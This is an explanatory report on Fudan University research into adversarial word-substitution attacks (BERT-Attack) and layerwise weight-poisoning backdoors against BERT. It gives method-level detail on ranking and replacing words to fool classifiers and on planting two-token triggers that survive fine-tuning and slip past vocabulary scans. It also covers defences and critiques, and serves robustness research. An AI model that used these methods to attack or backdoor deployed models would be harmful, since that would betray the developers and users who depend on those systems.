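# The Fudan NLP Group's research on adversarial attacks, backdoors and robustness testing, 2020–2021

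## The research group, BERT, and two ways to make a language model fail

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text which words tend to go together. With further training on labelled examples, it can sort film reviews into positive and negative or pick spam out of an inbox, and by 2019 the best models got more than nine in ten items right on several standard tests. Those tests used text that nobody had tampered with. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published three works on what happens when someone tampers with the text or the model. BERT, the language model that Google released in October 2018, is a target in all three.

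In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), Li, Ma and colleagues used one copy of BERT to find word changes that fool another. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), Li, Song and colleagues hid a backdoor in a model that other people would later train for their own purposes. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit that tests models on systematically altered text.

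### The group

Linyang Li is first author of both attack papers, and Xipeng Qiu, a professor in Fudan's School of Computer Science, is their corresponding author. Both papers appeared at EMNLP, a large annual computational linguistics conference. TextFlint was a much bigger project, with 34 authors. Tao Gui and Xiao Wang share first authorship of the original report, followed by Qi Zhang, and Xuanjing Huang is listed last, where senior researchers usually appear. In the conference version, Wang and Qin Liu come first and Gui is third. Only Qiu and Ruotian Ma are authors of all three works.

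The senior people among them belong to the Fudan NLP Lab, which Huang heads. Wu Lide founded it more than 40 years ago, and by its own account it is one of the earliest laboratories in China to study natural language processing (the handling of human language by computer). On its staff list, Qiu and Zhang are professors and Gui is a pre-tenured associate professor. Gui finished a doctorate at Fudan in 2021, the year of TextFlint, and now runs a smaller lab with Zhang inside Huang's group. Qiu leads the OpenMoss Lab, which began as part of the same group. "The Fudan NLP Group" is therefore several overlapping teams. Qiu's team developed the attacks, while the toolkit came mostly from the team of Huang, Zhang and Gui. Qiu's team also knew the training procedure it was attacking, and Qiu lists a 2019 best-paper award for a study of how to adapt BERT to text classification.

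### How BERT learns, and why people download it

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their model in two stages. The first, pre-training, needs no human labels and uses about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is one token, while a rarer word becomes several sub-word tokens. For example, "flightless" splits into "flight" and "less", with a mark on the second piece showing that it continues a word.

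The training program then picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random, and BERT has to predict the original tokens. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word, 80 per cent of the time. It substitutes a random word, such as "apple", 10 per cent of the time, and leaves "hairy" unchanged the other 10 per cent. The program doesn't always use the mask token because that token never appears in the second stage of training, and a model trained only on masks would be badly prepared for ordinary text. BERT is a masked language model, so it uses the words on both sides of the chosen token to make its prediction. OpenAI's GPT, the most similar model at the time, used only the words to the left. BERT is also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

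Fine-tuning comes next: further training on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. Here another special token matters, the classification token, CLS for short, which stands at the front of every input. It has no meaning of its own. Each of the model's layers (12 in the smaller version, BERT-base) mixes information from the other tokens into it, and what comes out at the top is a vector, a list of 768 numbers, that serves as a representation of the whole text. To build a classifier, a developer adds one layer that multiplies this vector C by a table of weights W with one row per class:

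probabilities = softmax(C · Wᵀ)

The multiplication yields one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. For a two-way choice between positive and negative, W holds 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers. The model's other 110 million or so come from pre-training, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

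Pre-training BERT takes far more computation than fine-tuning it. Pre-training BERT-base took four days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and the larger version took four days on 64. Devlin and colleagues report that anyone starting from the pre-trained model could reproduce all their results in at most an hour on a single cloud unit, or in a few hours on a graphics card. Google put the weights (the trained numbers) online for free. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) write that practitioners generally download weights from a public source because they can't train such models themselves. Few of them had any way to tell what BERT-base's 110 million weights contained.

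### Altering the text, altering the model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model errs, although a person would still give the original answer. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) includes one made from a film review that begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". A classifier of an older design than BERT classified the review as negative, with 78 per cent confidence. The researchers then changed five of its 40 words: "terrible" became "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The classifier now classified the review as positive, with 59.8 per cent confidence. The researchers had searched for a weakness left by ordinary training, without tampering with the classifier itself.

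An attacker can also leave every word of the review in place and insert a short string, so that it begins "This movie had cf terrible acting". "cf" is noise in an ordinary model's input, but if the attacker has already trained the model to connect "cf" with praise, it will classify the review as positive whatever the rest of the text says. Kurita and colleagues did this to BERT. When they inserted "cf" into a test sentence that called a film "lifeless", the model's confidence that the sentence was positive rose from 0.10 per cent to 100 per cent. A backdoor is behaviour of this kind, planted in training and dormant until a chosen trigger is in the input. Weight poisoning is planting a backdoor in a pre-trained model's parameters before others download and fine-tune them.

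The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The two attackers differ on all of these. An attacker who uses adversarial examples acts when the model is already in use. In the setting that Alzantot and colleagues assumed, and the Fudan researchers after them, this attacker knows nothing about the model's design, parameters or training data, which makes it a black-box attack. The attacker can submit texts and see the answers, but also needs the scores behind the answers, since a falling score is the only sign that a change has helped. This attack would therefore fail against a service that returned only labels. The attacker must also start a new search for each text.

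A backdoor attacker does the work in advance and can then use the same trigger on any text, but needs access at two points. The attacker must first get poisoned weights into the victim's hands, for instance by posing as a mirror site for a well-known model or by offering a version for a specialized field, and must later be able to slip the trigger into a text that the victim's system processes. In between, the victim fine-tunes the model, which the attacker cannot control. Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker does not even know the fine-tuning settings. The attacker does need data resembling the victim's, either the same dataset, which is plausible when it is public, or a substitute from a related field, such as one collection of reviews in place of another. The poisoned model must also do its normal job about as well as a clean one, or the victim may become suspicious and discard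 it.

### Why text is harder to perturb than images

Much of the early work on adversarial examples concerned images, and its methods do not carry over to text. A pixel is a number that can be changed by a tiny amount. An attacker with access to a model's internals can compute the gradient of the model's error, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel would increase the error. The attacker then changes all the pixels at once, each by too little for the eye to notice.

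Words are discrete, so an attacker can't move one per cent of the way from "terrible" to "horrific", and a gradient does not translate directly into a usable change. Models do convert tokens into vectors, and one can compute a gradient for those, but a step along it almost always ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Taking the nearest real word doesn't solve the problem because, as Alzantot and colleagues point out, a swap that ignores grammar produces an odd sentence. A black-box attacker has no access to gradients at all. Attackers therefore have to search through possible replacements, and there are many to search. If five words in a short review each have 50 candidate replacements, there are 50⁵ combinations, or more than 312 million.

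The other difficulty is that every change to a text is visible. A reader who compares the two versions of the film review will spot all five substitutions, so the attacker can only try to preserve the meaning, and even one changed word can ruin that. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), an alteration that also changes the correct answer defeats the purpose of the attack, since a model that then changes its verdict has made no mistake. Validity means that an altered text keeps its original meaning, and so its correct label.

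Checking validity requires human judges. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 of their altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3 per cent of the responses matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how much each altered text differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. The researchers call that a small difference, but this seems generous because 2.23 is near the middle of the scale.

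### How researchers score the attacks

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set out the measures that the BERT-Attack paper later adopted. The main one is after-attack accuracy, the share of test items a model still gets right after the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, an accuracy of 90 per cent, and an attack then makes it mislabel 780 of those 900. The classifier is still right on 120 of the 1,000, so its after-attack accuracy is 12 per cent.

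That number means little unless we also know what the attack required. One measure is the share of words changed, which for the review above is 5 out of 40, or 12.5 per cent. Another is the number of queries, or how many times per text the attacker had to submit input to the model and read the scores. The owner of a system may notice or limit queries, and the number needed rises steeply with text length. In their own attack on BERT, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885. They also report a similarity score, for which a separate model turns the original and altered texts into vectors and measures how closely these align. This score is easy to compute, but it relies on one model's estimate of meaning instead of a reader's judgement.

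Researchers measure backdoors differently, using the label flip rate, which is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

label flip rate = (triggered texts from other classes that the model puts in the chosen class) ÷ (all triggered texts from other classes)

If the chosen class is "negative", the attacker might insert the trigger into 500 positive reviews and count how many the model classifies as negative. If it misclassifies 450, the label flip rate is 90 per cent. A high rate indicates a strong backdoor, unlike after-attack accuracy, which is low when an adversarial attack is strong. Even a clean model has a rate above zero because it misclassifies some reviews. Kurita and colleagues measured 4.2 per cent on a clean BERT, equivalent to 21 of the 500 reviews. They also report accuracy on unmodified text to show whether the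 poisoned model could be mistaken for a normal one.

Three datasets recur in the experiments. IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, each labelled positive or negative and averaging more than 200 words. SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, uses the same labels for single sentences from film reviews, which average about 11 words. One changed word is about 9 per cent of a typical SST-2 sentence but less than half a per cent of a typical IMDB review, so percentages from the two are hard to compare. MNLI contains roughly 400,000 pairs of sentences from sources including transcribed speech, popular fiction and government reports. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it ("The dog is asleep", "The dog is awake") or does neither. Its test items are divided into a matched set, from the same kinds of source as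 the training pairs, and a mismatched set, from other kinds.

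## BERT-Attack: using BERT to find word changes that fool BERT

When Li and colleagues developed BERT-Attack, the method to beat was TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues. To replace a word, TextFooler takes as candidates its 50 nearest neighbours in a fixed set of word vectors, which other researchers had tuned so that synonyms lie close together. The neighbours are the same whatever sentence the word is in, so some don't fit. In one example that Jin and colleagues give, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". TextFooler checks each candidate's part of speech and uses a separate model to compare the sentence before and after the change, but these checks take time and still let some bad substitutes through.

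Li and colleagues took replacement words from BERT instead, since its predictions depend on the surrounding words. The target may be a BERT fine-tuned to classify reviews, while the attacker uses a separate copy of the original pre-trained BERT, which has not been trained on that task.

### Ranking the words

The attack first works out which words the target's answer depends on. It submits the text unchanged and records the logit for the correct label. It then submits the text again once for every word, each time with the mask token in that word's place. A word's importance is the resulting fall in the logit:

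importance of w = o(S) − o(S with w masked)

Here S is the text and o is the target's logit for the correct label. If the logit for "positive" is 3.0 for a whole review and 1.2 when "superb" is masked, "superb" scores 1.8. The attack ranks the words by this score and keeps a set percentage from the top, which limits how much of the text it can change. For a review of 215 words, the IMDB average, the ranking takes about 216 queries, nearly half of the 454 that the whole attack used on average.

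Li and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on the order in which it replaces words. On MNLI's matched set, the attack normally cuts BERT's accuracy from 85.1 to 7.9 per cent and changes 8.8 per cent of the words. When it took the words in random order, it cut accuracy to 20.2 per cent and changed 12.2 per cent of the words. When it started with the least important words, it cut accuracy to 27.2 per cent and changed 15.0 per cent of the words. Even in the worst order, the attack makes BERT misclassify most items, so much of the attack's strength must come from the replacement words.

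### Choosing the replacements

The attacker's BERT next processes the whole text once, and for each position the attack keeps the K words that BERT rates most likely there. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible instead of masking it as in pre-training. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), a later study that uses the attack, incorrectly describes it as masking the word. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat." If "cat" were masked, "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving "cat" visible tends to keep BERT's predictions closer to its meaning, although "dog" may still be among them. BERT can make predictions for visible words because its pre-training left unchanged some of the words it had to predict. Leaving the words visible also saves computation, because one run yields candidates for all of them, whereas masking would require a separate run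 for each word.

BERT's predictions do not separate synonyms from antonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" fit in many of the same places. For sentiment tasks, the attack therefore uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. Li and colleagues describe no such filter for tasks like MNLI, where an antonym could turn an implication into a contradiction. For all tasks, the attack discards stop words, such as "the" and "of".

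BERT's vocabulary splits some words into pieces, and BERT makes a separate prediction for each piece. To replace such a word, the attack combines the K candidates for each piece in every possible way. With K at 48, a common setting in later tests, a two-piece word has 48², or 2,304, combinations. BERT scores these by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, and the attack keeps the K combinations with the lowest scores. Skipping split words weakens the attack only slightly, raising after-attack accuracy on Yelp, a set of business reviews, from 5.1 to 7.1 per cent.

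The attack now goes down the ranked list, starting with the most important word. It tries that word's candidates one by one, querying the target each time, and stops as soon as the prediction changes. If no candidate changes it, the attack keeps the one that lowered the correct label's logit the most and moves to the next word. If the list runs out, the attack fails. With five words and 50 candidates each, this greedy search tries at most 250 replacements instead of every combination. But it never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss a combination that would have worked.

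One published example is an IMDB review by someone glad to have found a film they first saw in the early 1980s. It ends "i highly recommend it", and the target model classifies it as positive. When the attack changes "highly" to "inordinately", the prediction becomes negative. Masking "highly" must have lowered the positive logit enough to put the word near the top of the attack's list of words to change. BERT then read the sentence with "highly" unmasked and produced "inordinately", another adverb of degree, as one of its candidates. The antonym filter did not remove it because it is not an antonym of "highly". A person would still call the review positive, since the reviewer also says they could watch the film "over and over again". But "inordinately" means "excessively", so the sentence now has a different meaning and sounds unnatural. Much of the later dispute about the attack is over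 whether an altered text has to preserve the label or the meaning.

### Results against TextFooler

Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 test items per dataset. Besides Yelp, IMDB and MNLI, they used AG News (short news items on four topics), a collection of real and fake news articles, and SNLI, which has the same task as MNLI but uses sentence pairs based on image captions. In SNLI and MNLI, the attack alters either the premise (the first sentence) or the hypothesis (the second). In the table, the number before each slash is for BERT-Attack and the number after it is for TextFooler.

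| Dataset (average words) | Accuracy before attack, % | After-attack accuracy, % | Words changed, % | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (157) | 95.6 | 5.1 / 6.6 | 4.1 / 12.8 | 273 / 743 |
| IMDB (215) | 90.9 | 11.4 / 13.6 | 4.4 / 6.1 | 454 / 1,134 |
| AG News (43) | 94.2 | 10.6 / 12.5 | 15.4 / 22.0 | 213 / 357 |
| Fake news (885) | 97.8 | 15.5 / 19.3 | 1.1 / 11.7 | 1,558 / 4,403 |
| SNLI hypotheses (8) | 89.4 | 7.4 / 4.0 | 12.4 / 18.5 | 16 / 60 |
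| SNLI premises (18) | 89.4 | 16.1 / 20.8 | 9.3 / 33.4 | 30 / 142 |
| MNLI matched, hypotheses (11) | 85.1 | 7.9 / 9.6 | 8.8 / 15.2 | 19 / 78 |
| MNLI matched, premises (21) | 85.1 | 11.9 / 25.3 | 7.9 / 26.5 | 44 / 152 |

On the longer texts, BERT-Attack and TextFooler leave BERT with similar accuracy, but BERT-Attack is more efficient. On Yelp, it changes about six words per review, compared with about twenty for TextFooler, and needs little more than a third as many queries. It is also faster, taking 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

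TextFooler does better than BERT-Attack on SNLI hypotheses, though it changes more words. The hypotheses average only eight words, and Li and colleagues suspect that replacements based on context make less sense when there is so little of it. They suggest adding ordinary synonym lists for such cases. They also write that average after-attack accuracy is below 10 per cent. Across the seven test sets, counting MNLI's matched and mismatched sets separately, the average is about 9.3 per cent with the hypothesis figures and about 12.0 per cent with the premise figures.

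The method also works on other models. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 12.4 per cent on IMDB, and that of an older kind of network fell from 96.0 to 1.1 per cent on Yelp. The altered texts are less effective against models they were not made to fool. When Li and colleagues tested models on IMDB reviews altered to fool a different model, accuracy was still 71 to 87 per cent, so most of these changes depend on quirks of a particular model. On MNLI, accuracy was only 43 to 60 per cent, possibly because the changes altered the correct answer for some pairs, which would make any good model appear to fail on them.

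### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Li and colleagues' own human test supports the same conclusion. They gave three people a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, 100 of each from IMDB and from MNLI, and took the majority answer. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 0.91 for the originals to 0.85 for the altered reviews. On MNLI, it fell from 0.90 to 0.70. The researchers explain that the two sentences of an MNLI pair share many words, and that changing these makes the pair hard to judge. Even if that is right, the drop casts doubt on the validity of these examples. In one published example, the second sentence states that all the rooms have balconies, and the attack changes the first from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The model's answer changes from contradiction to neutral. The new answer is defensible, since "some" suggests "not all" more strongly than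 "many" does.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran BERT-Attack, TextFooler and two other attacks on BERT models fine-tuned on AG News and Yelp. They took 100 word substitutions from each attack and showed crowd workers an 11-word window of text before and after each change, with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. BERT-Attack averaged 2.55, and only 7 per cent of its substitutions scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree". TextFooler averaged 3.47, with 24 per cent above 5.

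Most successful attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated the chance that all the changes in a text are acceptable:

P(valid) = Σ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, and q is the share of single substitutions that people accept. If q is 0.07, a text with one changed word has a 7 per cent chance of being valid, and a text with two has about a 0.5 per cent chance. The sum is less than 2 per cent for BERT-Attack and about 4 per cent for TextFooler.

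The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. They argue that the estimate is, if anything, too high, because readers probably become less forgiving as the changes add up. But if acceptable substitutions cluster in the same texts, more texts are valid than the formula implies. The figure is also rough because so few substitutions in a sample of 100 were accepted. The standard is strict too, and "inordinately recommend" would probably fail it even though the review is still positive.

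Hauser and colleagues blame the low ratings on loose limits. The BERT-Attack version they ran could change up to 40 per cent of the words, and it required a sentence similarity of only 0.2, where TextFooler required 0.878. It also set no minimum similarity between the old word and the new one. When they added a minimum of 0.5, measured between word vectors, BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.4 to 20.7 per cent on AG News and from 93.5 to 49.5 per cent on Yelp. About half of the attacks on Yelp still worked, which fits poorly with the paper's title. The researchers then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, and its success rate fell to 7.5 per cent on AG News and 11.1 per cent on Yelp.

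In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about short reviews altered by nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8 per cent of the original reviews, 85.9 per cent of TextFooler's and 71.1 per cent of BERT-Attack's. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so BERT-Attack makes the label considerably harder to identify, though far less so than Hauser and colleagues' estimate for meaning might suggest. Participants also judged 63.9 per cent of BERT-Attack's texts to be computer-altered, against 21.4 per cent of the originals.

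Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, filtered the output of BERT-Attack and other methods to build a benchmark, AdvGLUE, from tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests that includes SST-2 and MNLI. They report that around 90 per cent of the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead people, but their own breakdown shows that this is an overstatement. On SST-2 they removed 89.8 per cent of BERT-Attack's successful examples. Automatic filters removed 66.9 per cent of the total for failing to fool two other models and 12.0 per cent for changing more than 15 per cent of the words. Human judges then rejected about half of the remaining examples on SST-2 and about 80 per cent on MNLI. The human test was demanding, since at least four of five people had to agree on the original label, and trained annotators averaged only 80.4 per cent on unaltered MNLI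 pairs.

The examples that survived still caused models to fail. ELECTRA-large, a successor to BERT that was not used to generate them, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. The benchmark is hard by design, because Wang and colleagues kept word changes only if they fooled all three of the models used for filtering. It also contains typos, distracting additions and examples written by people. On the 324 examples from BERT-Attack alone, ELECTRA-large scored 47.95 and the best model, ALBERT, scored 73.49. One of these examples describes a clever idea as "far smaller funny than the original", which is clumsy but still clearly negative.

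These findings are compatible with those of Hauser and colleagues. Many of BERT-Attack's successes are unfair tests, but models also fail many fair ones. An after-attack accuracy of 5.1 per cent therefore exaggerates a real weakness in BERT.

### The group's defences

In the BERT-Attack paper, Li and colleagues tried adversarial training as a remedy. They ran the attack on MNLI's training data, added the altered texts under their original labels and fine-tuned the target model further. After-attack accuracy on the matched set rose from 7.9 to 23.1 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered text fell only from 85.1 to 84.6. The attack still fooled the model on most items. If the alterations change the correct answer for many pairs, this training also teaches the model some wrong labels.

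*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) then compared existing defences under common rules. The team, from Fudan and the University of California, Los Angeles, included Linyang Li. They required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 and capped the candidates per word, the share of words changed and the number of queries. They recommend FreeLB++, which alters word vectors instead of words. During training, it shifts the vectors in the direction that most increases the model's error and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Earlier versions kept these shifts very small, and the team removed the limit. On IMDB, accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 5.8 to 39.9 per cent, and accuracy on untouched reviews also rose slightly. On AG News, accuracy under attack rose from 27.2 to 41.8 per cent, but a rival defence based on random masking reached 49.5 per cent.

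Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, used BERT's ability to fill in masked words to defend against attacks. Their system makes several copies of an incoming text, masks random words in each, inserts extra masks and has BERT fill them all in. It then classifies every copy and averages the results. The refilling may overwrite some of the attacker's words, and the attacker's chosen combination is less likely to survive in every copy. When BERT-Attack had 48 candidates per word, the defence raised accuracy from 3.2 to 44.5 per cent on IMDB, but only from 14.1 to 22.5 per cent on AG News. With 12 candidates, accuracy on IMDB with the defence was 76.7 per cent. The three researchers, two of whom helped create BERT-Attack, argue that long candidate lists damage the meaning of the text and recommend that future attacks work under tighter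 limits, a position close to that of BERT-Attack's critics.

### Larger language models

BERT-Attack was still a standard point of comparison in November 2026, and BERT was still a target. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) presents an attack trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It reports that this attack lowers accuracy on MNLI's matched set to 0.90 per cent by changing 3.2 per cent of the words, while BERT-Attack lowers it to 7.90 per cent by changing 8.8 per cent. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* applies BERT-Attack to newer models as well, but the largest, a version of Flan-T5, has only 250 million parameters.

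There is less evidence on today's large language models, partly because the method cannot be applied to them directly. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) explains that a large model used as a classifier receives an instruction along with the text and writes its answer in words, which a program then converts into a label. Unless the operator also reveals the probabilities behind those words, BERT-Attack lacks the scores it needs for ranking.

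Simpler substitutions that need no scores also cause errors. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) includes synonym substitution among four kinds of wording change that, according to Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), cause failures even in fact-checkers built on modern large language models. The 2026 paper's version picks about 10 per cent of the words in a claim at random and replaces them with dictionary synonyms, without searching for the words the model's answer depends on.

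## Layerwise weight poisoning: a backdoor meant to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can erase a backdoor because it changes weights that the backdoor may depend on, and the victim's training text almost never contains the trigger. Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but their attack had two weaknesses. Fine-tuning in larger steps erased much of the backdoor, and a defender could find the trigger by trying every word in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues tried to fix both weaknesses in the layerwise poisoning paper.

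### The earlier attacks

The simplest earlier method is BadNet, which other researchers developed for image models. To apply it to text, the attacker trains the model on a mixture of normal texts with correct labels and texts that contain a trigger and carry the attacker's label. This training does nothing to help the backdoor survive later fine-tuning.

RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning), the attack by Kurita and colleagues, does prepare it. It uses two losses, which are measures of error. The poisoning loss L_P is high when the model fails to give triggered texts the attacker's label, and the fine-tuning loss L_FT is high when the model does badly at the victim's task. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A fine-tuning step moves the weights against the gradient of L_FT, by an amount that depends on the learning rate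 η. To a first approximation, the step also changes the poisoning loss:

change in L_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradients are (1, 2) for poisoning and (2, −3) for fine-tuning. The product is 2 − 6 = −4, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the step raises the poisoning loss by 0.04 and weakens the backdoor. RIPPLe trains the model to avoid such conflicts by minimising

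L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is 4λ in the example and zero whenever the product is positive. An attacker without the victim's data estimates L_FT from a similar dataset.

The full attack adds a step called embedding surgery. The attacker picks ten words that strongly suggest the chosen class, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews, and averages their vectors. The attacker then replaces the trigger word's vector with this average before poisoning begins. Because the trigger is rare, later fine-tuning barely changes its vector.

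BadNet, RIPPLe and RIPPLe with embedding surgery all reached a label flip rate of 100 per cent on SST-2 when the attacker had access to the victim's dataset and the learning rate was 0.00002, a common choice for BERT. Kurita and colleagues then raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and updated the weights after every 8 texts instead of every 32. The rates fell to 39.5 per cent for BadNet, 50.5 for RIPPLe and 63.1 for RIPPLe with embedding surgery. The learning rate accounted for most of the drop, since smaller batches alone left RIPPLe with embedding surgery at 99.7 per cent. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) also reports that, among the settings tried, only the learning rate had a marked effect.

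Kurita and colleagues also proposed the vocabulary scan. A defender inserts each word in turn into a sample of texts, measures the label flip rate and plots it against how common the word is. On SST-2 the triggers stood out as rare words with very high flip rates. The researchers expected triggers made of several words to require better defences.

### Poisoning every layer

Li and colleagues build on earlier findings that the lower layers of a deep network hold general knowledge, while the upper layers adapt to the task. BadNet and RIPPLe calculate the poisoning loss from the top layer's output. Training can then store most of the backdoor in the upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most. The Fudan attack calculates the loss at every layer, so the lower layers also have to respond to the trigger.

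At each layer, the attack takes the vector of the classification token, which BERT normally passes to the classifier only after the last layer. One shared classifier F turns each of these vectors into class probabilities. The attack then adds up the losses:

L = Σᵢ [ ℓ(F(Ĥᵢ), Y_T) + ℓ(F(Hᵢ), Y) ]

Hᵢ is the vector at layer i for a clean text, Ĥᵢ is the vector for the same text with the trigger, Y is the correct label and Y_T is the attacker's label. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the stated label. If the classifier uses the layer 1 vector of a triggered review and gives "negative", the attacker's label, a probability of 0.2, the loss at that layer is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.9 would lower the loss to about 0.11. Changes to higher layers can't lower this loss, so training must change layer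 1 or the word vectors below it.

The equation printed in the paper has H and Ĥ swapped, which would train the model to give clean texts the attacker's label and triggered texts the correct one. The version above matches the paper's description of the method.

### A trigger in two parts

The second change concerns the trigger. Li and colleagues took four rare tokens, "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn", and chose two at random to form a combined trigger. Either token alone should do nothing. To achieve this, the attack adds a third kind of training text, which contains one of the tokens and keeps its correct label:

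L = Σᵢ [ ℓ(F(Ĥᵢ), Y_T) + ℓ(F(H̃ᵢ), Y) + ℓ(F(Hᵢ), Y) ]

H̃ᵢ is the vector for a text with one of the two trigger tokens, and Ĥᵢ is now the vector for a text with both. The printed equation again swaps the clean and triggered vectors, which is corrected here. In the paper's example, the model rates a favourable review of a thriller as positive with 98 per cent confidence. Adding "cf" leaves the rating positive at 98 per cent, while adding "cf" and "bb" in different places changes it to negative with 99 per cent confidence.

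BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 tokens, so a scan for single-token triggers has to test that many candidates. To scan for two-token combinations, a defender would have to try about 466 million unordered pairs, each on a sample of texts. Li and colleagues ran the single-token scan, using every word in SST-2 as a possible trigger. It exposed single-token triggers but not combined ones. Scanning every pair is a crude way to search, though, and they did not test methods that use the model's weights to reconstruct a trigger.

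### How much survived fine-tuning

Li and colleagues ran experiments on film reviews, where the attacker's target label was "negative", and on spam detection, where it was "not spam". The spam data come from the Lingspam and Enron email collections. They poisoned each model with one dataset, then fine-tuned it on the same dataset or the other one for that task. They inserted one trigger per text. The fine-tuning learning rate was 0.0001 for reviews and 0.00005 for spam. The table gives label flip rates in per cent.

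| Fine-tuning data | Poisoning data | Clean model | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise, one token | Layerwise, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
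| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 |

On SST-2 the layerwise backdoor survives far better than the older ones, but it still fails on more than four in ten triggered reviews. It also lowers accuracy on normal text. A clean model scored 92.5 per cent, compared with 91.0 for RIPPLe, 89.5 for the layerwise attack with one token and 87.5 with two. A victim who knew what BERT usually scores might notice the five-point loss with two tokens.

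The learning rate of 0.0001 is also unusually high. Li and colleagues put the normal range for BERT at 0.00002 to 0.00005, and at 0.00002 all the attacks they compared worked on SST-2. The success rates of BadNet and RIPPLe began to fall at about 0.00005 and were below 50 per cent at 0.00007. The layerwise method therefore helps most against a victim who uses a higher learning rate than usual. Raising the rate beyond 0.0001 did not help the victim, because the model then stopped learning the task properly.

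The attack is weakest when the attacker poisons with short texts and the victim fine-tunes on long ones. When Li and colleagues poisoned a model with SST-2 and fine-tuned it on IMDB, the flip rate was only 15.0 per cent, compared with 8.6 for the clean model. They suspect that text length is the cause, since one token has little influence in a 230-word review. With five triggers per review the rate rose to 40.4 per cent, and with ten to 55.7, compared with 37.0 for BadNet and 17.5 for RIPPLe. But a human reader would easily notice ten meaningless tokens in a film review.

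On Lingspam, the single-token version has a large advantage when the attacker poisons with Enron, but none when the attacker poisons with Lingspam itself. The two-token trigger beats the single token in all four spam tests but loses to it in all four review tests. Li and colleagues had not expected the spam results. They suggest that the model has to learn a link between the two tokens and that fine-tuning does not easily erase this link, but they did not test this explanation.

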